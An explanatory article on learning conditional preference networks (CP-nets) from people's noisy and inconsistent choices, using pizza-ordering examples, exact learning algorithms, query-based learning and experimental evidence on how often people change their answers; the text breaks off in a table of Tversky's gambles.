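# Learning preference models from noisy and inconsistent choices

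## What does it mean to learn someone's preferences from choices?

Preference learning is the task of inferring, from a person's past choices, what they would choose in cases nobody has observed. The result is a preference model, a compact description of how the person orders a large set of options. Recommender systems, product configurators and other decision aids need such models because their users will not rank thousands of items. The evidence is usually poor. People vary their orders, contradict themselves and settle for what is in stock, so a method that requires a model to agree with every recorded choice may find none. One remedy is to learn a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. Any remedy depends on what a recorded choice means, especially whether the chosen option was the best of all options or only the best of those available.

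Much of the research uses conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues gave the standard account of them in *CP-nets* (2004). Siler's *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Optimal Choices* (2017) explains them with the example of a customer ordering pizza.

### From a ranking to a set of rules

The pizzeria has three toppings: pepperoni, peppers and mushrooms. Each topping is a feature with two values, present or absent. An outcome is one complete pizza, with a value for every feature, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. With n two-valued features there are 2^n outcomes: 1,024 for ten toppings, more than a million for twenty, and more than a billion for thirty. A full ranking orders all of them, so with many toppings it is too long for a customer to list, and with enough toppings it is too long for a computer to store.

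A CP-net replaces the list with preference rules about single features. Siler's customer has these:

| Feature | Situation | The customer prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | always | pepperoni |
| Peppers | pepperoni on the pizza | peppers |
| Peppers | no pepperoni | no peppers |
| Mushrooms | pepperoni and peppers | no mushrooms |
| Mushrooms | pepperoni, no peppers | no mushrooms |
| Mushrooms | neither | mushrooms |
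| Mushrooms | peppers, no pepperoni | not known |

The preference about peppers depends on whether there is pepperoni, which makes pepperoni a parent of peppers. Mushrooms have two parents, pepperoni and peppers, and pepperoni has none. A CP-net consists of a graph, with an arrow from each parent to the feature that depends on it, and a table of rules for each feature. Siler deliberately left the last line of the mushroom table blank, because a model learned from limited evidence may well have gaps.

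With three toppings, the saving is trivial, as seven lines cover eight pizzas. With twenty toppings and at most two parents for each, eighty lines are enough to cover more than a million pizzas. This saving depends on the limit on parents, because a feature with k two-valued parents needs up to 2^k lines. A single topping that depended on all nineteen others could need 524,288 lines.

Each rule holds "all else being equal" (*ceteris paribus*). For a feature X, the rule u : x ≻ x′ means that the customer prefers x to x′ whenever X's parents have the values u and the remaining features have the same values in both outcomes, whatever those values are. Laing (2020), in *Conditional Preference Networks*, gives the example of someone who prefers a leather sofa to a fabric one, which doesn't imply that they would choose a small second-hand leather sofa over a large new fabric one.

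A rule directly compares only swap pairs, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in exactly one feature. The eight pizzas form twelve swap pairs. The pepperoni rule orders four of them, the two rules about peppers order two each, and the three known mushroom rules order one each, for a total of eleven. No known rule orders the twelfth pair, peppers alone and peppers with mushrooms.

### Comparing two pizzas

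Pizzas that differ in several features need a chain of swaps. Siler asks whether the customer prefers a pizza with only pepperoni to one with only mushrooms. Start from the mushroom pizza. Adding pepperoni is an improvement, since this customer always prefers pepperoni. The pizza now has pepperoni and mushrooms but no peppers, and in that situation the customer prefers no mushrooms, so taking them off is an improvement too. What remains is the pepperoni pizza:

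mushrooms ≺ pepperoni and mushrooms ≺ pepperoni

One outcome dominates another when a chain of single-feature improvements like this leads from the worse to the better. Boutilier and colleagues proved that in acyclic CP-nets, where no path of arrows leads from a feature back to itself, one outcome dominates another exactly when every ranking compatible with the rules puts it higher.

If we ignore mushrooms, the three rules about pepperoni and peppers rank the four remaining pizzas: both toppings, then pepperoni alone, then plain, then peppers alone. Pepperoni alone goes against the customer's wish for peppers, and plain goes against the wish for pepperoni, yet pepperoni alone ranks higher. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (1999) found this pattern surprising in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, the paper that introduced CP-nets. The form of the rules gives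 priority to the parent, here pepperoni, even though no rule states that pepperoni matters more.

Sometimes no chain runs between two outcomes in either direction, so they are incomparable. For example, pepperoni alone and the pizza with all three toppings are incomparable because the only improvement available from either one leads to pepperoni with peppers, the best pizza of all. Filling the gap in the mushroom table would not make them comparable, because the missing line concerns pizzas without pepperoni. It would, however, settle the comparison between peppers alone and peppers with mushrooms. As Siler notes, incomparability may mean that the customer has no preference, that nobody knows the preference, or that the model is too restrictive to express it.

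That last possibility is a drawback of compression. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) describes a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who would choose the wine to suit the food or the food to suit the wine. Each feature is then a parent of the other, and no acyclic CP-net can represent these preferences. A cyclic net can, but some cyclic nets are inconsistent, meaning that an outcome dominates itself. Most work on learning therefore uses acyclic nets, which are always consistent.

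### Finding the best pizza

The best outcome takes very little work to find. Put the features in an order in which every parent comes before the features that depend on it, then go through them once, giving each the value the customer prefers in view of the values already set. Boutilier and colleagues call this the forward sweep. For the pizza it runs as follows:

1. Pepperoni has no parents, and the customer prefers it. Put it on.
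2. With pepperoni on the pizza, the customer prefers peppers. Put them on.
3. With both on the pizza, the customer prefers no mushrooms. Leave them off.

The pizza with pepperoni and peppers is the unconditional optimum, the outcome the customer prefers to all others when every feature is free.

Now suppose the restaurant has run out of pepperoni. The sweep is the same, except that it skips any feature that the restriction has already fixed. Without pepperoni, the customer prefers no peppers, and with neither on the pizza, the customer prefers mushrooms. The resulting mushroom pizza is a conditional optimum, which is the best outcome among those that satisfy a given restriction. It differs from the usual order in all three toppings, although only one was out of stock. A restriction on a feature that nothing else depends on has a smaller effect. If every pizza had to include mushrooms, the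 customer would still choose pepperoni and peppers.

The sweep works because any pizza that satisfies the restriction can be turned into the same final pizza by going through the free features in the same order and setting each to its preferred value. Each step either improves the pizza or leaves it unchanged. For example, if the restriction is no pepperoni, a pizza with only peppers first loses the peppers and then gains mushrooms, while a pizza with peppers and mushrooms just needs to lose the peppers. Both end as the mushroom pizza, which must therefore dominate them. The time needed grows only in proportion to the number of features.

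There are two conditions. First, the tables must contain the lines the sweep needs. If the pizza had to have peppers and could not have pepperoni, the sweep would stop at the gap in the tables, leaving two candidates that the rules cannot rank. Second, the restriction must fix the values of particular features, as "no pepperoni" does but "at most one topping" does not. Laing points out that finding the best outcome under arbitrary restrictions requires dominance tests.

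Those tests are hard in general, because a chain may have to change a feature and later change it back. For example, the only chain from the pizza with only peppers to the one with all three toppings takes the peppers off, adds mushrooms, adds pepperoni and then puts the peppers back. Leaving the peppers on and adding the other two toppings fails in either order, because adding pepperoni first produces the unconditional optimum, which no change can improve, and adding mushrooms first depends on the missing rule. A program that searches for chains has to consider such detours and back out of dead ends, and both can become very numerous as the number of features grows.

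The difficulty of dominance testing depends on the shape of the graph. For two-valued features with at most one parent each, Boutilier and colleagues gave a search whose running time grows with the square of the number of features, and they showed that the shortest chain can itself be that long. In *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks*, Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2013) reduced the time for such nets to linear, with an algorithm that decides whether a chain exists without writing it out. For acyclic nets in general, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst cases. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) contains a proof that the problem remains NP-hard even when no feature has more than three parents. For nets with cycles, Goldsmith and colleagues proved that dominance testing is PSPACE-complete,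 which most theorists believe is harder still.

It is often enough to find an order that the rules do not contradict, which a program can do quickly for any two outcomes of an acyclic net. Boutilier and colleagues suggest this for a seller who wants to list more attractive products first. The list will be consistent with the rules, but the customer may not prefer each item to the next.

### Four kinds of choice data

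Boutilier and colleagues expected people to state their rules themselves, and argued that such conditional statements come naturally. Siler is less hopeful, citing studies in which non-experts often struggled to write a CP-net that matched even the preferences they claimed to have, let alone their actual choices. An algorithm can instead infer the rules from behaviour. What it can infer depends on which of four kinds of record it has.

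A pairwise comparison records that a person chose one outcome over another when offered both. Most algorithms that learn CP-nets start from such comparisons. For example, a party guest offered a pepperoni pizza and a mushroom pizza might take the pepperoni. The record doesn't show whether the guest wanted pepperoni or wanted to avoid mushrooms. It is also awkward to use, because checking whether a proposed CP-net agrees with it may require a dominance test. Such records seldom arise on their own. Laing observes that people online usually pick from tens or thousands of items, so a system that needs pairwise comparisons has to prompt users for them.

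In a swap comparison, the two outcomes form a swap pair, meaning they differ in only one attribute, such as pepperoni with peppers and pepperoni alone. Only the peppers can explain the choice, so it supports exactly one rule about them. But it doesn't identify the parents, the other toppings that the preference depends on. The customer may want peppers because there is pepperoni, because there are no mushrooms, or on every pizza, and finding out which takes more swap comparisons with those toppings changed. People probably answer such narrow questions more reliably than broad ones, but someone has to ask them, because a shop that only watches its customers will rarely see anyone choose between two products that differ in only one way.

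Siler's thesis is about a third kind of record, which pairs the option a person chose as best with the restriction they chose under. An example is "No pepperoni available; ordered mushrooms." If the customer chose the pizza they liked best among those available, this record gives three pairwise comparisons, because they must prefer the mushroom pizza to each of the other three pizzas without pepperoni. With twenty toppings and one out of stock, a single order would give 524,287 comparisons. Checking a proposed acyclic CP-net against the record takes one forward sweep and no dominance test.

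When the learner already knows which features are parents of which, it can read one rule from a choice for each feature that was free. Bigot, Mengin and Zanuttini (2014) make this point for unrestricted choices in *Learning Probabilistic CP-nets from Observations of Optimal Items*. An unrestricted order for pepperoni and peppers yields three of the customer's rules: pepperoni always, peppers with pepperoni, and no mushrooms with both. It doesn't show what the customer would want without pepperoni, no matter how many times it is repeated. The mushroom order, placed when pepperoni had run out, supplies two of the missing rules but no rule for pepperoni itself, which the customer had no chance to choose.

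To get such records, a seller must note what was available at each order as well as what the customer bought. Siler considers this situation common, since restaurants and many online services let people choose from everything in stock. Laing objects that real menus often cannot be described by fixing the values of a few features. Laing's more serious objection is that a person who picks one song from a list today may pick another from the same list tomorrow, so a single choice does not prove that the chosen item was the best option.

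A choice history is the easiest record to obtain but the hardest to interpret, because it lists the outcomes a person chose and leaves out the alternatives they rejected. If one of a customer's receipts is for a mushroom pizza, the pepperoni may have run out, the customer may have wanted a change, or mushroom may be their real favourite and the other receipts the exceptions. Bigot and colleagues treat each item sold as the best outcome for some user at some moment, and use the frequencies to estimate probabilities for the rules. Laing assumes that every outcome was available each time and uses how often each was chosen as a proxy for preference. She accepts that frequency and preference can differ, since someone may prefer the expensive sandwich but buy the cheap one most days. A model fitted to those purchases would rank the cheap sandwich first, which Laing thinks is appropriate when the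 goal is to predict what the person will pick.

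## Why does exact learning fail when choices conflict?

Exact learning means finding a model that agrees with every observation, assuming that all the observations are correct. Good exact learners for CP-nets find both the parents and the rules, and have been proven to work under that assumption. When a customer's choices conflict, an exact learner either finds no CP-net or finds one with dependencies that the customer doesn't have.

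### Adding one feature at a time

Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009), in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, gave a procedure that later work has reused. It starts with an empty CP-net and adds the features one by one. To add a feature, it looks for parents among the features already in the net, trying no parents first, then single features, then pairs, up to a fixed limit. For each candidate set, it tries to fill in a table of rules that agrees with all the observations. If this works, it adds the feature to the net. If no candidate set works, it tries the feature again after adding more possible parents. The procedure ends when every feature is in the net, or fails when a full pass adds nothing. The graph can't contain a cycle, because the procedure always adds parents before the features that depend on them.

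The observations here are pairwise comparisons, which often leave it unclear which feature mattered, so the tables are hard to fill in. Dimopoulos and colleagues proved that learning from such comparisons is intractable in general. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) reports that the difficulty remains even when the two outcomes differ in at most two features.

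The algorithm avoids this by turning each candidate table into a 2-SAT problem, a list of conditions with at most two alternatives each, which a computer can solve quickly. But it is certain to succeed only if the comparisons follow from some CP-net in an especially direct way, which Dimopoulos and colleagues call transparent entailment. Swap comparisons always meet this requirement if the net is acyclic and its tables have no gaps. Dimopoulos and colleagues also proved that if a person's preferences form a CP-net, a net learned from enough randomly drawn transparent comparisons will probably agree with most new ones.

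Siler keeps this outer procedure but replaces the comparisons with records that pair a restriction with the customer's choice under it.

### Filling in a table, line by line

Siler's table-building step takes a feature, a candidate set of parents and all the records. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty table.
2. Take the next record. If its restriction fixes the feature, skip the record, because the customer had no say about that feature.
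3. Otherwise, read the feature's value in the chosen outcome, and the values of the candidate parents in the same outcome.
4. If the table has no line for those parent values, add one stating that the customer prefers the chosen value.
5. If the table has a line for those parent values with the opposite preference, stop and reject the candidate set.
6. If the existing line agrees with the record, leave it alone. After the last record, return the table.

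Suppose the pizza customer has placed three orders:

| Order | Out of stock | Pizza ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | pepperoni and peppers |
| 2 | pepperoni | mushrooms |
| 3 | peppers | pepperoni |

Pepperoni needs no parents. Order 1 adds the line "prefers pepperoni", the program skips order 2, and order 3 agrees with the line.

Peppers must have at least one parent, because the customer included them in order 1 and left them off in order 2. Making pepperoni the parent removes the conflict, because order 1 then supplies the line for pizzas with pepperoni and order 2 supplies the line for pizzas without it.

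For mushrooms, having no parents fails for the same reason. Peppers as the only parent also fails, since orders 2 and 3 both lack peppers but only one has mushrooms. Pepperoni as the only parent works, because the orders include mushrooms exactly when they lack pepperoni.

The learned net has five lines and agrees with all six of the customer's known rules. It also fills the gap in the original mushroom table by predicting that the customer would want mushrooms on a pizza with peppers and no pepperoni. None of the orders directly supports this prediction, which comes from trying small parent sets first. Without order 3, either pepperoni or peppers would have worked as the only parent of mushrooms, and the result would have depended on which one the program tried first.

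### What Siler proved

A good fit has to mean that each recorded choice is the only optimum under its restriction. If it meant only that nothing beats a recorded choice, an empty CP-net would fit any records, because it has no rules. Siler proved that any net the algorithm returns fits the records in the stricter sense (soundness). The forward sweep through the finished net cannot produce an outcome different from the recorded one, because some table would then contain a line that contradicts the record, and step 5 would have rejected that table. The sweep cannot meet a gap either, because step 4 would have added the missing line.

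Siler's version of the algorithm is also complete: if any acyclic CP-net within the limit on parents fits the records, the algorithm will return one. Suppose such a net exists but the algorithm gets stuck. Order the features so that each comes after its parents in that net, and take the first feature that the algorithm failed to add. Its parents in that net have all been added, so the algorithm must have tried them as a candidate set. They can't produce a conflict, because the net fits every record, so the algorithm would have added the feature. The version for pairwise comparisons has this guarantee only in special cases.

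The running time is O(m·n^(k+3)) for m records, n features and at most k parents per feature. The algorithm makes up to n passes over up to n remaining features, tries roughly n^k candidate parent sets for each feature, and builds a table for each set in time proportional to m·n. The running time is polynomial only because k is fixed. With twenty features, raising the limit from two parents to five multiplies the bound by 20³, or 8,000.

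### One unusual order

Exact learning fails if we add a fourth order in which everything is in stock and the customer has pepperoni alone. Orders 1 and 4 agree on pepperoni and mushrooms and differ only in peppers. Whatever parents the program tries for peppers, those parents have the same values in both orders, so one line of the table would have to contain a preference both for and against peppers. Step 5 therefore rejects every candidate set, and the algorithm returns nothing, not even the rule about pepperoni, which no order contradicts.

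No exact learner can fit two different choices made under the same restriction, because at most one of them can be the only optimum of an acyclic CP-net. When the features are ordered with parents first, the parents of the first feature on which the choices differ have the same values in both outcomes. The net can therefore prefer only one of the two values for that feature. Leaving that line blank would avoid the contradiction, but the net would then predict nothing about the feature.

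Choices can conflict even when the menus differ. Suppose the customer orders pepperoni and peppers when everything is in stock, and a plain pizza when the mushrooms have run out. The pizza with pepperoni and peppers was still available the second time. If it is the best of all eight pizzas, it must also be the best of the four without mushrooms, so no acyclic net fits both orders.

Sometimes a model can still fit every choice, including a stray one, and then the damage is harder to notice. For example, a customer might have placed twenty ordinary orders, all for pepperoni and peppers with everything in stock. One day the peppers run out. The customer's rules favour pepperoni alone, but the customer is tired of pepperoni and orders a plain pizza.

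Pepperoni can no longer join the net without parents, because twenty orders include it and one doesn't. Peppers can, since the customer always had them when they were available. On the next pass the program tries peppers as a parent of pepperoni and finds that every order fits the rule of pepperoni if there are peppers and no pepperoni otherwise. The learned net has the arrow reversed, and it predicts a plain pizza whenever the peppers run out.

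The twenty ordinary orders can't correct this, because all of them had peppers. Their number wouldn't have mattered anyway, because the learner treats a line in the table the same whether one order supports it or a hundred do, and it rejects a parent set after a single contrary order. It can't classify a choice as a lapse, so it has to treat every disagreement as evidence of a dependency.

### How soon a stray choice turns up

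Suppose that a feature has no parents and that the customer takes its preferred value 95% of the time. To keep the feature parentless, an exact learner needs every free observation of it to agree, meaning every order in which no restriction fixed its value. For twenty free observations, the probability is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

For ten such features, each observed freely twenty times, the probability that all of them come through is

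(0.95^20)^10 = 0.95^200 ≈ 0.000035,

or about 1 in 28,500. In nearly every case, then, the learner must either invent a parent for at least one feature or give up. Even a customer who takes the preferred value 99% of the time produces a clean record for all ten features only about 13% of the time.

These figures assume that lapses are independent across orders and features, which may be too pessimistic for people who change their whole order when they want variety. If all ten features always lapsed together, in one order out of twenty, the chance of a clean record would be 0.36 again.

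Under either assumption, more data makes exact learning more likely to fail. If a customer follows their usual preference on a single feature 95% of the time, the chance of seeing no disagreement in a hundred free observations is less than 1%. A statistical method would normally use the extra orders to become more certain of the customer's usual preference.

### What Siler's experiment measured

Siler tested the algorithm on customers simulated with 100 random acyclic CP-nets, each with ten two-valued features and at most two parents per feature. From each net, Siler generated sets of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 records. To generate each record, Siler drew a restriction at random and computed the optimum under it.

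Restrictions were drawn in two ways. The uniform method made every possible restriction equally likely, so each of the ten features had the same chance of being free, fixed at one value or fixed at the other. An average record therefore fixed between six and seven features, and only one restriction in 59,049 left all ten free. The other method fixed each feature with a probability of 10%, to simulate a restaurant that occasionally runs out of something, and about 35% of its records had no restriction.

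Siler then compared the learned net with the true one over all pairs of outcomes, using two scores. The first was the share of the true net's preferences that the learned net reproduced. The second, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of preferences the two nets share by the number found in either, so it also penalises false preferences. The baseline was a second random net, unrelated to the customer.

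On the smallest sets of records, the learned nets scored worse on average than the random ones, except on Jaccard similarity with the lightly restricted records. Filling in the missing lines of the learned tables at random helped only slightly, so those lines can't have been the whole problem.

Larger sets gave better results, particularly with the uniform method, where the learned nets came close to the true ones. Siler's explanation is that a lightly restricted record is more informative by itself, but further ones soon repeat what the learner already has. Unrestricted records, for example, all contain the same outcome, so about twenty-eight records in a set of eighty would be copies of a single order. Heavier restrictions keep putting the customer in new situations, which reveal new rules.

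Siler concludes that the results are discouraging for the cases that motivated the work, in which a shop has a modest number of orders from a nearly full menu. Inconsistency did not cause this serious weakness, since every simulated customer chose the true optimum every time. Siler argues separately that large sets of real choices would probably contain inconsistencies, for instance because people sometimes want variety, and that these would make the algorithm fail. The fourth pizza order shows that this reasoning is sound. But the experiment did not measure how often the algorithm fails on inconsistent records, or how much false parents would harm its predictions.

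### Learning by asking questions

A program that can question the customer doesn't have to wait for the right item to go out of stock. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, studied two kinds of question. In a membership query, the program presents two outcomes and asks whether the customer prefers the first to the second. In an equivalence query, it presents a whole CP-net and asks whether the net is correct. If it isn't, the customer supplies a counterexample, a pair of outcomes that the net gets wrong.

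In their main example, a robot chooses evening outfits for Susan. There are six items of clothing, each with two options. Susan likes a red shirt if her jacket and trousers match and a white one if they don't, but the robot's current rule is that she always prefers red. One evening the black trousers are dirty, so the robot lays out a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. Susan swaps the shirt for a white one, which is a counterexample to this rule.

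The robot now has two outfits, and Susan preferred the red shirt with one and the white shirt with the other. At least one item that differs between the outfits must be a parent of the shirt. The algorithm finds a parent by binary search. It combines some items from one outfit with the rest from the other, asks which shirt Susan prefers with the mixture, and narrows the range in which a parent must lie. Two questions are enough to identify the trousers. All the membership queries are swap comparisons.

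For a CP-net with r rules and e arrows over n features, the algorithm needs at most r + e + 1 equivalence queries and e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries. Susan's net has six rules and two arrows, so nine equivalence queries and six membership queries are always enough. Even with a thousand features, finding a parent takes at most ten membership queries.

The algorithm is this efficient because it treats every contradiction as proof of a missing parent. If Susan had simply felt like wearing white that evening, it would still have searched for one. The search can only end by naming a feature, and the algorithm never removes a parent it has added, so the false parent would stay in the net, as in the plain pizza example.

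### Why corrections alone are not enough

Koriche and Zanuttini proved that equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn acyclic CP-nets efficiently. Their proof uses a feature whose preferred value flips only when every feature in a small hidden group of other features is present. With 1,024 features, the hidden group has ten members, and there are more than 10^23 possible groups.

A user can give counterexamples that are truthful but unhelpful. If the learner proposes a net in which the flip never happens, the user points to an outcome in which every feature is present. This shows that the proposal is wrong but rules out no possible group. If the learner proposes a net in which some combination triggers the flip, the user picks an outcome that contains this combination and few other features. This eliminates only the groups that lie entirely within that small set of features, which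 are a tiny fraction of the total. For large enough n, no polynomial number of such corrections can identify the group. Membership queries solve the problem because the learner can choose which outcomes to ask about.

The result doesn't contradict Siler's running time, because the number of parents grows with the number of features in the proof, whereas Siler holds it fixed.

How much the result matters in practice depends on what an equivalence query represents. Koriche and Zanuttini see it as a model of passive learning, in which a program predicts what the user will choose and each wrong prediction is a counterexample. On this reading, a program that only watches and accepts corrections may make very many mistakes before it gets the CP-net right. Alanazi and colleagues doubt that real systems work like this. A shop needs to predict the best product, not the preference between any two products,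 and it is unreasonable to expect shoppers to check a CP-net for errors. They therefore studied learning from membership queries alone.

Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith (2013) had already dropped the equivalence query in *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, but they gave up exactness to do so. Their program first asks for a general preference about each feature, such as whether the user usually prefers a red guitar or a gold one. It then asks about random pairs of outcomes and looks for parent features that explain the answers. If it finds no satisfactory table for a feature, it keeps the general preference, so it always returns a CP-net.

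One set of simulations used nets with about one arrow per feature and required ten relevant comparisons before accepting a table. The learned nets agreed with 98% of the true preferences for four features and 65% for twelve. In the larger nets, most of the shortfall came from pairs that the learned net could not order, and only 2% were wrong. Requiring twenty comparisons reduced agreement for twelve features to 42%, which Guerin and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

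The method always returns a net, but it doesn't tolerate noise. It assumes consistent answers and never presents the same pair twice, so it can't detect when a user would answer differently the second time. A stray answer could rule out a feature's correct parents and leave the feature with false ones or with only its general preference. The simulated users answered from fixed CP-nets, and Guerin and colleagues left inconsistent answers to future work.

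### Missing and wrong answers

Alanazi and colleagues learn nets in which each feature has at most one parent by asking, for each topping, whether the customer wants it on a pizza with none of the other toppings, then on a pizza with all of them. If the tables have no gaps, matching answers mean that the topping has no parent, and different answers mean that it has one, which binary search will find. For n two-valued features and e arrows, this takes at most 2n + e log₂ n questions, or 92 for sixteen toppings. They also extended the method to nets whose features can have more parents, which requires more starting questions for each feature.

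With so few questions, a wrong answer to either starting question can make the learner add a parent that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Alanazi and colleagues therefore studied users who answer "I don't know" to certain questions and users who answer certain questions wrongly. In both cases, an adversary chooses the affected questions in advance, and repeating a question always gets the same response.

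Exact learning is impossible without limits on the adversary. If one of n features has k parents, each line of its table covers 2^(n−1−k) swap pairs. If the user answers none of the questions about those pairs, the learner cannot determine that line from any other questions. With ten toppings and two parents, a line covers 128 of the 5,120 swap pairs, so losing 2.5% of the answers prevents exact learning if they all concern the same line. If a feature depends on all the others, a single missing answer prevents it.

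When the bad answers are more spread out, the learner can check an answer by asking about similar cases. To find out whether the customer wants peppers on a particular pizza, it asks the same question about each neighbouring pizza, meaning one that differs in a single topping other than peppers, and takes a majority vote. Only a change to a parent of peppers can alter the true answer, so at most k of the n − 1 neighbours should have a different true answer.

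With ten toppings and at most two parents each, there are nine neighbours. The method is guaranteed to work if no group of nine neighbours contains more than four missing answers or, for the user who makes mistakes, more than one wrong answer. The learner needs to ask the extra questions only where an answer is missing. But it can't recognise a wrong answer, so to guard against them it has to take a vote on every question, which multiplies the number of questions by nine.

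This fixes the problem and still identifies the exact CP-net, but it assumes that each variable has a limited number of parents, that errors don't cluster, and that the user is willing to answer many near-identical questions.

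## How inconsistent are people, and why?

When people in experiments answer the same question twice, up to a third of their answers change. An exact learner treats each change as evidence that it has missed a dependency between features. But people choose differently on different days for many reasons, few of which involve a dependency or even a mistake.

### Eight causes of inconsistency

Researchers often use "noise" for anything their model doesn't predict. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith (2017), in *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search*, give very different examples: a person selects the wrong item from a list, picks a meal that a guest will also enjoy, or likes something less than before. They add that people want variety and can't always work out which of many options is best.

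The table applies these and some other causes to a restaurant customer. A mistake here is a choice that goes against what the person wants at that moment, all things considered.

| Cause | Example | Is it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The customer wants pepperoni and taps "peppers" | Yes |
| Near-indifference | The customer likes peppers and mushrooms about equally and takes whichever comes to mind | No |
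| Wish for variety | After a week of pepperoni, the customer orders a plain pizza | Usually not |
| Circumstances the record omits | The customer is sharing with a vegetarian | No |
| Lasting change of taste | The customer goes off pepperoni in March and never orders it again | No |
| Deliberate randomising | The customer can't decide between two pizzas and tosses a coin | No |
| Cyclic preferences | The customer prefers pepperoni to mushroom, mushroom to plain, and plain to pepperoni | Disputed |
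| Preferences the model cannot express | The customer wants the wine to suit the food, and will change either one to get a match | No |

Better records would remove some of this inconsistency. A feature in a CP-net can describe the situation as well as the product, so a restaurant that knew about the vegetarian guest could make "vegetarian at the table" a parent of pepperoni. Siler suggests that when someone makes two different choices in what look like the same conditions, the program should ask which is the default and when the other is better. Dated receipts would help with the change of taste, since the orders before March and those after it may each be consistent.

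No amount of care in recording helps when the model is too narrow. Suppose the diner who matches wine to food likes meat with red wine best, then fish with white wine, with both mismatched meals far behind. The diner places three orders:

1. With everything available, the diner orders meat and red wine.
2. When the red wine has run out, the diner orders fish and white wine.
3. When the meat has run out, the diner orders fish and white wine.

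Each order is the best meal available. But orders 1 and 2 show that the preferred food depends on the wine, and orders 1 and 3 show that the preferred wine depends on the food. An acyclic CP-net can represent only one of these dependencies, so an exact learner fails after three choices that contain no mistakes. Preferences like this make up a third of the possible rankings when there are two features with two values each. The four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways, and in 8 of these the two best outcomes share no feature value. No acyclic CP-net agrees with any of those eight rankings.

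Indifference causes a similar problem. *Making CP-nets More Useful* describes a child who wants only toys in a favourite colour and doesn't care about their other features. A standard CP-net must include a strict preference for each feature, so the child's arbitrary picks among toys of the right colour will soon contradict any rule about the other features.

### The same question twice

Economists have measured inconsistency mostly with gambles, because they can state a gamble exactly and repeat it without the person getting full or tired of the taste, as they might with food. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, had 80 people choose between 100 pairs of gambles, with prizes from £0 to £30, and then repeat the task a few days later. About a quarter of the answers changed, even though participants could say they had no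 preference. Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, found that nearly a third of participants reversed their choice when a question was repeated.

A reversal rate is higher than the rate at which people depart from their usual choice, because a departure on either occasion produces a reversal. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability ε, independently each time, the two answers differ with probability

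2ε(1 − ε).

Setting this equal to 0.25 gives ε ≈ 0.15. A person who reverses a quarter of their answers could therefore be giving their usual answer about 85% of the time. This is an average. Some questions have an obvious answer that hardly anyone changes, while on others a person may choose almost at random. Practice makes some people more consistent, but not others.

Food preferences look even less stable in a survey by Kamishima and Akaho, which Allen and colleagues cite. Consumers ranked ten kinds of sushi, then scored each kind minutes later. In 68% of cases, the scores implied a different order from the ranking. But a ranking of ten items contains 45 pairs, and one changed pair is enough to count as a disagreement. If each pair had an independent 2.5% chance of changing, about 68% of people would still contradict themselves, since 1 − 0.975^45 ≈ 0.68. Ranking and scoring are also different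 tasks, so some of the disagreement may come from the change of method. The survey is strong evidence that one person's complete set of answers will usually contain a contradiction, but weak evidence that people are often wrong about any particular pair of sushi.

### People who compare AI outputs

Companies that train chatbots also depend on repeated human judgements. They pay people to compare a language model's answers, then use the comparisons to train the model to give answers that people prefer. The usual published statistic is how often two raters agree. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that the raters who supplied OpenAI's training data agreed about 73% of the time.

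The rate at which raters disagree with each other suggests an upper limit on how often they disagree with themselves. If a rater's judgements on separate occasions are independent, raters will on average contradict themselves no more often than they contradict a randomly chosen colleague, because a colleague can differ in taste as well as in mood or attention. The average self-disagreement on those comparisons was therefore at most about 27%, close to the rate for gambles. It could have been far lower, because two raters who never changed their minds would still disagree whenever one preferred short answers and the other preferred detailed ones.

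### Changing the answer on purpose

In most repeated-choice experiments, the repeats are far apart and nobody warns the participants about them. A changed answer could mean that the person forgot the first one, wasn't paying attention or had changed their mind. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) ruled out most of these explanations in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*. They asked some questions three times in a row and told participants about the repeats beforehand. Even then, 71% of participants gave different answers to at least one of these questions. They switched mainly on the hard questions, where neither gamble was clearly better.

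Someone with even a slight preference for one gamble should pick it all three times. Indifference could explain the switching, but some participants paid a small fee to have a coin toss decide, which an indifferent person wouldn't do. At least some people seem to like randomising. They may be hedging, since someone who can't tell which gamble is better may feel safer having picked each at least once.

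This means that a person's two different answers to the same question can both be what they wanted, and that a learner won't necessarily find a single true preference by asking again.

People seek more variety when they choose several items at once. Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, let students choose a snack for each of three weekly classes. Only 9% of those who chose one snack at each class took three different snacks, compared with 64% of those who chose all three at the first class. The students, snacks and dates of eating were comparable, so the difference came from the timing of the decision. The same customers would seem to have fairly steady tastes if they bought snacks weekly, but no favourite if they bought them in bulk.

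People who choose in advance may overestimate how tired they will get of their favourite, so some of that variety may be a mistake after all. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999) give another reason to think so in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*. When their participants chose sequences of songs, they often switched to songs they liked less, and enjoyed them less than they would have enjoyed hearing a favourite again. But people also tended to remember varied sequences more fondly. Whether they chose badly depends on whether they wanted to enjoy the music at the time or remember it fondly, and we can't tell which from the songs they chose.

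### Do people have cyclic preferences?

A cycle would be a more serious problem than an occasional switch. If a customer really prefers pepperoni to mushroom, mushroom to plain, and plain to pepperoni, no ranking or acyclic CP-net can describe these preferences. The traditional argument that such preferences are irrational is that the customer might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original pizza and less money.

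The classic evidence comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
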